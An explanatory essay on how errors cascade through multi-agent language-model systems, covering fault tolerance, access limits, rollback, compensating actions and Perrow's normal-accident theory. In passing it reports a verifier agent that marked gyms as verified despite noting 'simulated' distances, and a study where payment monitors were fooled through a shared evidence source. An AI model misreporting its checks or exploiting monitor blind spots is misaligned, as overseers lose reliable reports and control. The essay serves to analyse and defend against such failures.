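Computer scientists call a fault Byzantine if the component may misbehave in any way, such as by sending 40,000 to one neighbour and 80,000 to another. Byzantine fault-tolerant protocols make components exchange what they have received, over several rounds of messages, until all the sound ones settle on the same value. In the classic setting, this works only if fewer than a third of the components are faulty, so a group of seven can tolerate two. The protocol doesn't check whether the agreed value is correct, so seven agents that all misread the half-year table will agree on 40,000.

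*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams of seven language-model agents can withstand six faulty members. The "faulty" agents were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside a single GPT-4o mini, with no instructions to mislead the others. In the first mathematics test, between 63% and 71% of the agents' answers were right before any discussion, so the weaker agents were often right. If all six had always been wrong, at most one answer in seven (14%) could have been right.

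A later test was harder because only one agent in seven started with the right answer. The team still chose that answer on every question, in all six topologies. A classifier used each model's internal activations to estimate whether its answer was correct, and the team favoured the answer with the highest average score. When GPT agents stated their own confidence instead, teams got only 20% to 40% of the safety questions right.

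Each task had only ten questions, which Zheng, Chen and colleagues chose because strong models did well on them and weak ones did badly. The classifier also needs labelled training answers and access to the models' internals. The experiment is better evidence for weighting agents by measured reliability than for exceeding the one-third limit, which applies to the worst case, where faulty components send whatever false messages do the most damage.

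### Isolation and least access

Isolation gives each agent its own machine, its own copy of the files or its own context. On Martin's team of 1,000 agents, a program that crashed one machine would not crash the others. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate context for each task and each client, so that material from one job can't leak into the next. Isolation contains crashes, damaged files and leaked information, but it doesn't stop one agent from accepting another's wrong message. It also makes agents depend more on handoffs, where caveats tend to get lost.

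Least access means giving an agent only the data and tools its subtask requires. An analyst agent with read-only access to the sales table may still miscalculate, but it can't corrupt the table for everyone else. Jarmak describes an incident in which the same failure could reach both a database and the data needed to recover it. A warning in the prompt would not have changed that, because warnings don't remove access. Restricting access takes extra administration and sometimes leaves an agent without a tool it turns out to need.

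The boundary must also block writes from agents that the orchestrator has replaced. If a research agent is slow and the orchestrator gives its subtask to another, the first agent may keep running and later save an old figure over the new one. Jarmak describes a remedy in which each assignment has a number, and the file or database rejects any write with an outdated number. Every file or database must then check the numbers, and the current agent's write can still be wrong.

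### Going back to a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state. Restoring it removes every error made since that point, along with any good work. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and its environment together. If only the files were restored, the context would still describe edits that no longer exist. AgentRewind also keeps a memory of earlier attempts so the agent can try something else.

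Saving everything at every checkpoint uses a lot of resources, so *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends storing only what has changed since the last one. It also warns that rolling back one agent may require coordinating with others working at the same time. Users of the coding tool Cursor have reported that undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of unrelated agents, according to *ACRFence* (2026).

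The larger problem is that restoring a checkpoint does not undo actions outside the system. In an example from *ACRFence*, an agent transfers money, and its software then restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent writes the request again with a new reference number, so the bank accepts it as a second payment. A conventional program would typically resend the old number, which lets the bank recognize the duplicate. Ordinary code can make an agent's requests reuse the same number by creating it once and storing it outside the checkpoint. In one benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, attaching such a number to every write cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

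### Actions that cancel other actions

When a system can't restore the outside world to its earlier state, it may be able to offset what it did with a compensating action, such as cancelling a booking. Database researchers developed this idea in the 1980s and called it a "saga". A saga divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

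*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to teams of agents. One example is a trip with five bookings: a flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system can cancel the train, the Berlin hotel and the first flight, then plan again. It also records which bookings depend on which, so it can replan only the affected part of the trip.

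The record of completed actions is useful even without the rest of the system. In another of their tests, traffic slowed at 1:00 pm while a driver was bringing wedding guests from an airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan sent the driver to the airport at 1:05, although he had already been there at 12:40. A log that agents can't rewrite would expose this mistake. But the evidence for the whole system is thin. Chang and Geng work through four planning problems and report no success rates, and OpenAI's o1 found a workable new wedding plan without their system.

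Compensation contains half-finished jobs, but cancellations can carry fees, and the offsetting action may itself fail. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or showing readers a paragraph about falling sales. Ding and colleagues suggest linking every external action to the records that justified it. If the 40,000 proved wrong, the system could then list the articles and orders that relied on it. They found that only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed offered any form of rollback. For an action that can't be undone, a delay before release gives better protection but slows the system.

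### A second route to the evidence

None of these boundaries stops a false figure that looks right. To catch one, a checker needs evidence that did not pass through the agent it is checking. The spare link in the Flat workflow worked similarly, carrying an undamaged copy past the verifier. Using a different model as the checker is not enough. When Kim, Garg and colleagues had one model mark another's answers, the marking model overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

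Wang and colleagues cite a study of monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way to fool them exploited a source of evidence the monitors shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best alternative, which counted the monitors' votes, blocked 7.4%.

In their own study of 95 failed runs, 68 contained evidence against the error before the run ended. In 60 of those, an agent had the evidence in its input and did nothing with it. One verifier, for example, noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. The language model that recommended provenance records for many of these runs also judged how often other safeguards could have reached the error:

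| Safeguard | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% | 12% |
| A statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start | 67% | 18% |
| Checking a belief against the environment before acting | 43% | 18% |
| A rule for ending stalled runs | 40% | 15% |
| Human review | 33% | 0% |
| Tests | 21% | 8% |
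| A checkpoint | 1% | 0% |

Checkpoints score so low because they don't detect errors by themselves. If something else had found the error, restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the error after the restore.

These percentages are estimates from sandboxed research and programming tasks in which no agent changed an outside system. Least access and compensating actions would matter more for agents that pay bills or edit customer records.

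### One agent instead of a team

The simplest way to stop errors from spreading between agents is to use only one agent, which can't lose a caveat in a handoff or leave checking to a teammate. In Liu's text games, a single agent that remembered everything did far better than a chain of agents that passed along short notes, but no better than a chain in which each agent received the full record.

A single agent also has no internal barriers to contain a fault, so an early mistake stays in its context and can affect everything that follows. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which planting wrong outputs in a model's history made its later steps less accurate. In their own example calculation, an agent goes wrong on 3% of steps, and each later step taken with the error uncorrected has a 5% chance of ruining the task for good. After 100 steps, the agent has about a 5% chance of being on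 a correct path if it never recovers from errors, and about a 60% chance if it has a 25% chance of recovering at each step.

Teams can provide that recovery, but they don't always. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 teams with one faulty member did better than a faulty agent working alone. But when Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents and centralized teams with equal token budgets, the two succeeded about equally often.

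A single agent plus a separate checker with its own access to the sources is a sensible default for work that fits in one context. For example, one agent could look up the heat-pump figures, calculate the change and write the paragraph, and a second could check the paragraph against the sales table before it goes out. None of these experiments compared that arrangement with a well-isolated team given the same planted faults. A larger team makes more sense when the work is too big for one context, when its parts need different permissions, or when it splits into small steps whose answers a program can compare.

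## Are cascades inevitable in complex agent systems?

Each gate, spare copy or checkpoint is another component that can fail or interfere with the rest. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied this problem in nuclear plants and other risky technologies, and concluded in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people design and run them. If agent systems are of this kind, no set of safeguards can rule out cascades.

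### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow's later encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* traces these accidents to two properties. One is interactive complexity, which means that a system's parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault can show up somewhere unexpected. Perrow calls an assembly line linear because a failure in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

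A system is tightly coupled if a change in one part quickly affects others and there is little slack to absorb it. The summary of the book *Normal Accidents* on AHRQ PSNet, a US health agency's site, describes tightly coupled processes as ones that have to finish within a certain period once they have started.

Perrow's "normal accident", or system accident, requires both properties. Two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way nobody anticipated, and the effects spread before anyone understands them. "Normal" means the accident follows from how the system is built, not that it happens often. Perrow distinguishes it from the far more common component failure accident, which people could have prevented.

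His main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A false signal stopped the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators. Backup pumps started, but someone had left the valves in their pipes closed. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A newly installed indicator light should have warned the operators, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

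The operators saw a high water level in a tank connected to the reactor. They had been trained not to overfill it, so they cut back the emergency water supply. The reading was correct but misleading, because the core was losing water. Over half of the core melted. According to Perrow, the rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not recognized the problem. Three of the four failures had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone.

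### Where agent systems fall on Perrow's chart

Perrow places systems on a two-by-two chart of complexity and coupling. Nuclear plants are complex and tightly coupled. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, because they can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Most manufacturing is linear and loosely coupled. Dams are linear but tightly coupled, so engineers can understand why a part failed but can't stop the failure from damaging other parts.

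Agent systems can fall in any quarter of the chart. The placements below are judgements, not measurements.

| Agent system | Interactions | Coupling | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline with a person approving each handoff | Mostly linear | Loose | Assembly line |
| Automatic pipeline that acts on its own result | Mostly linear | Tight | Dam |
| Team that shares memory | Complex | Loose if work can wait, tight if agents act on new entries immediately | University or nuclear plant |
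| Agents of several organisations that trigger one another's actions | Complex | Tight unless they agree on delays or limits | Nuclear plant |

The heat-pump pipeline is closer to a dam than to a nuclear plant, because the error's whole route is easy to understand once a developer sees the sales table. Perrow would call this a component failure accident, which is preventable. Most cascades in the experiments are also of this kind, because researchers usually planted one fault and followed its effects.

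Shared memory makes interactions harder to foresee, because other agents may use an agent's output as evidence months later. Perrow lists such feedback loops among the features of complex systems, along with indirect information and components that serve several parts of a system.

When agents belong to several organisations, nobody may know which agents are involved. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may think its agents are dealing only with human customers when some customers are using their own agents. The company can't inspect or pause the customers' agents.

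*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) describes a fictional 2028 outage in which agents at many companies switch to other cloud providers at the same time. A second provider is a useful substitute for one company, but when thousands of companies rely on the same substitute, a failure at the first provider can overload the second. Because the scenario is fictional, it illustrates the mechanism without showing how likely it is.

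Real systems have been less tightly coupled than this. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) judged that AI was already complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They expected that to change. In 2026, companies outside software development still rarely connected agents deliberately. In the staged systems that Reid and colleagues heard about, an agent often passed on the full original context, which left less room for misunderstanding.

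### Time, buffers and substitutes

Perrow's list of what makes coupling loose or tight translates fairly directly into choices about agents:

| What matters | Looser coupling | Tighter coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A result waits before publication | The next agent acts on it immediately |
| Buffers | Agents edit a draft copy | Agents edit the live file |
| Substitutes | Another agent or source can supply the figure | Only one agent can reach the source |
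| Order of work | The team can postpone or repeat a subtask | Each step must follow the last without delay |

Bianchi and colleagues recommend a screen that asks the user to confirm an operation as a simple buffer. They cite reports of children ordering toys through Alexa without their parents' knowledge, which they could do because the voice assistant had access to a credit card. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, adds that slow human decisions can act as a buffer, for example when a court receives an algorithm's sentencing recommendation. But Maas warns that people may approve a machine's requests out of habit, in which case confirmation delays the operation without anyone checking it.

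The delay needed depends on how long people take to find an error. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues (2025), a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". Other agents then order materials, schedule overtime and book trucks for ten times the real demand. Reid and colleagues suggest planting this error in a simulation and timing how long a manager takes to trace it. Developers could compare that time with the suppliers' cancellation deadlines. If the manager needs two days and the orders become final after one, the system is too tightly coupled for the manager to prevent the loss. Holding large orders for two days would help, but would also delay correct orders.

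Perrow points out that tightly coupled systems need central control, because responses have to be fast and only the top levels see the whole system, but complex systems need local control, because only the people close to a problem can understand an unexpected interaction. The same dilemma arises in agent systems with an orchestrator. The orchestrator can stop the whole team but often reads only summaries, while the subagent that has seen the evidence may have no authority to stop anything.

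### Monoculture as a hidden connection

Agents that never exchange messages can still fail together if they run on the same model. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse in their 2025 risk analysis for Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. It is one of six failure modes they describe for agents within a single organisation. The others are cascading reliability failures, communication failures, conformity bias, poor models of what other agents know, and conflicting goals.

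They compare four settings: a single agent, an orchestrator with specialist subagents, a swarm working on one problem, and a network of agents with separate long-term jobs. They judge that exposure to the six failure modes grows as the settings become more complex. They base the ratings on their reading of the research, not on failure rates measured in each setting.

Reid and colleagues also invent an example in which five fraud-detection agents have different jobs but share a base model. When criminals start using a phrase that the model misreads, all five agents approve the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. To test for this, Reid and colleagues suggest giving every agent the same transactions, including new kinds of fraud. If the agents sometimes disagree about familiar fraud but all miss the new kind, they probably share a blind spot. Comparing only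 the agents' wording could be misleading, because they can express the same mistake in different words.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses the term "strong coupling" for agents that are too close and too similar, whereas Perrow's "tight coupling" concerns time and slack. Five identical agents could each have a week to check their work and still miss the same fraud. More time helps only if a person or another agent uses it to look at different evidence.

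### Organisations with few accidents

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others began to study why some organisations that run dangerous technology have so few accidents. Their work on these "high-reliability organisations", to which the psychologist Karl Weick also contributed, covered aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids. The researchers emphasised leaders who put safety first, thorough training, learning from near misses, and spare equipment and staff.

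Aircraft carriers offer a partial answer to Perrow's dilemma about control. The navy has a strict chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that this authority doesn't extend to ordering a landing. A team of agents could follow the same rule, so that any agent can hold an irreversible action but none can force it through. This rule would have stopped the simulated software release that went ahead despite a security agent's "block".

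Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that people and AI systems in high-risk work must together function as a high-reliability organisation. That may be difficult with language models. The high-reliability organisations La Porte and Consolini described had "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", but developers often can't predict how a model will respond to a new input. Maas adds that developers may not know what a near miss looks like in some AI systems.

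Dulac and colleagues also argue that these organisations don't refute Perrow, because they are neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit the handoffs between them and keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct mistakes. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier can delay or divert its planes. The safety records of these organisations are therefore better evidence that loosening coupling helps than that a tightly coupled system can be run safely.

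In 1993, the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons. According to Perrow, who is hardly a neutral judge, Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate. Sagan also showed how group interests could prevent organisations from learning from accidents. However, none of the incidents led to an accidental nuclear war, so a defender of high-reliability theory could argue that the last safeguards worked.

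### Was Three Mile Island a normal accident?

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 1999 that Perrow's concepts were too vague to classify systems reliably and that the theory explained very few accidents. In 2001, he argued that even Three Mile Island was not a normal accident, because management failures, particularly failures to pass on information, could explain it. Perrow's own observation that three of the four failures had happened before gives this some support. Perrow answers that the company did not try very hard to prevent accidents, but that one would eventually have happened even if it had tried hard.

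That answer is hard to test because, after an accident, investigators can usually find something that people could have done differently. Normal accidents hardly exist if every such finding makes the accident preventable, but almost any accident could count as normal if none does.

Writers on AI apply the term inconsistently. Bianchi and colleagues write that the Chernobyl disaster unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, but Perrow says that Chernobyl, Challenger, Bhopal and Exxon Valdez were not true system accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in all four. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) claims that any system will produce normal accidents at a large enough scale, but Perrow limits the claim to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

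Even a complex, tightly coupled system can have an ordinary accident. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes how a Patriot missile defence system failed to stop a missile that killed 28 US soldiers in Saudi Arabia in 1991. A timing error in the software grew while the system ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they did not treat the upgrade as urgent.

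Developers should therefore hesitate to call a cascade inevitable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly says that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to an AI system must first describe the relevant interactions. In the heat-pump example, describing them reveals one bad instruction, which the developer can change.

### When every component works

Dulac and colleagues agree that complexity and tight coupling raise the risk of accidents, but reject Perrow's conclusion that accidents are inevitable. In their view, Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. Engineers can also simplify a system, loosen its coupling or remove a hazard altogether. They don't need to foresee every cause of an accident to prepare for one. Lifeboats, for example, are useful whatever makes a ship sink.

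They also criticize both schools for assuming that accidents begin with broken components. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999, and investigators concluded that its software had probably treated a signal from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut off the engines. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but the designers had not accounted for how the two would interact. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the same point to AI, and *EAIR* (2026), on agent teams in companies, examines failures at the boundaries between agents.

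The heat-pump error fits this description better than Perrow's, because every agent followed its instructions. A second research agent with the same instruction would probably have returned the same bare number.

Nancy Leveson's method, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst asks which rules the whole system must obey and why nothing enforced them, rather than which part broke. One rule here is that an annual figure must cover twelve months. Some component must be responsible for enforcing it, with access to the dates and the power to stop publication. But someone has to think of the rule first. A company that issues refunds can list most of its important rules, but a team doing open-ended research probably can't.

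### Do safeguards and coordination create new failures?

Perrow argues that safety devices can cause accidents because they add parts and interactions. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added for safety broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Maas expects the same problem in AI, where monitors, automatic fail-safes and tripwires can fail quietly or react in unexpected ways.

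In three agent systems, a safeguard or its failure combined with another component's behaviour to hide a problem or keep an error in place. A failed safety check in Gemini CLI disabled two later checks. MemClaw's duplicate filter could reject corrections. Some Magentic-One runs ended with answers that no agent had written after a content filter stopped the runs.

Coordination can also add failures. In a study by Kim, Gu and colleagues, hybrid teams had more coordination failures than centralized teams (12.4% against 1.8%), but they did not fail many more tasks.

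The experiments don't support Perrow's pessimism, because they don't show safeguards causing at least as much harm as they prevent. Lineage graphs and evidence checks greatly increased the share of usable results, although Maat's record was less clear because more than a third of its halts were false alarms.

These experiments are a weak test of the theory, though, because most of them planted one fault at a time and a normal accident requires at least two. Suppose each of two faults ruins 5% of runs on its own. If their effects are independent, the two together should ruin 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or about 10%. If they ruined 60%, the faults would be interacting in the way Perrow describes.

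Testers can't try every combination of faults. The fifteen faults in *MAS-FIRE* form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three, and each combination can also vary in timing and in which agents it affects. A system can therefore pass every single-fault test and still fail when two minor faults coincide.

### How much "inevitable" means

Cascades are inevitable in the sense that almost any system will fail if it runs often enough, but engineers can still make them much rarer. If a harmful cascade has a one in 10,000 chance of happening in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one cascade over 10,000 runs is about 63%. Reducing the per-run risk to one in 100,000 lowers that chance to about 10%.

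Perrow's stronger claim is that people should abandon, scale back or completely redesign some systems because an accident could be catastrophic. Bianchi and colleagues reject abandoning AI as a whole. But a developer can give up one arrangement of agents much more easily than a country can give up a power plant, and Maas notes that AI systems are easier to reconfigure. If a team of agents that shares memory proves too unpredictable, its developer can replace it with a pipeline or remove its ability to act.

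Perrow also explains why few accidents become catastrophes. Hundreds of chemical plants had the potential for a disaster like Bhopal, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984, but only one such disaster happened. The US government counted 17 releases with the same catastrophic potential in the United States over 20 years. None became another Bhopal, because other conditions were missing, such as the right wind or a large population nearby without warning.

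A cascade among agents also does serious harm only if several conditions are met. The wrong heat-pump figure has to reach an agent that can spend money, that agent has to act on it, and the error has to go unnoticed until the order is final. A developer who can't guarantee that the figure is right can still require a person to check large orders against the original sales table.
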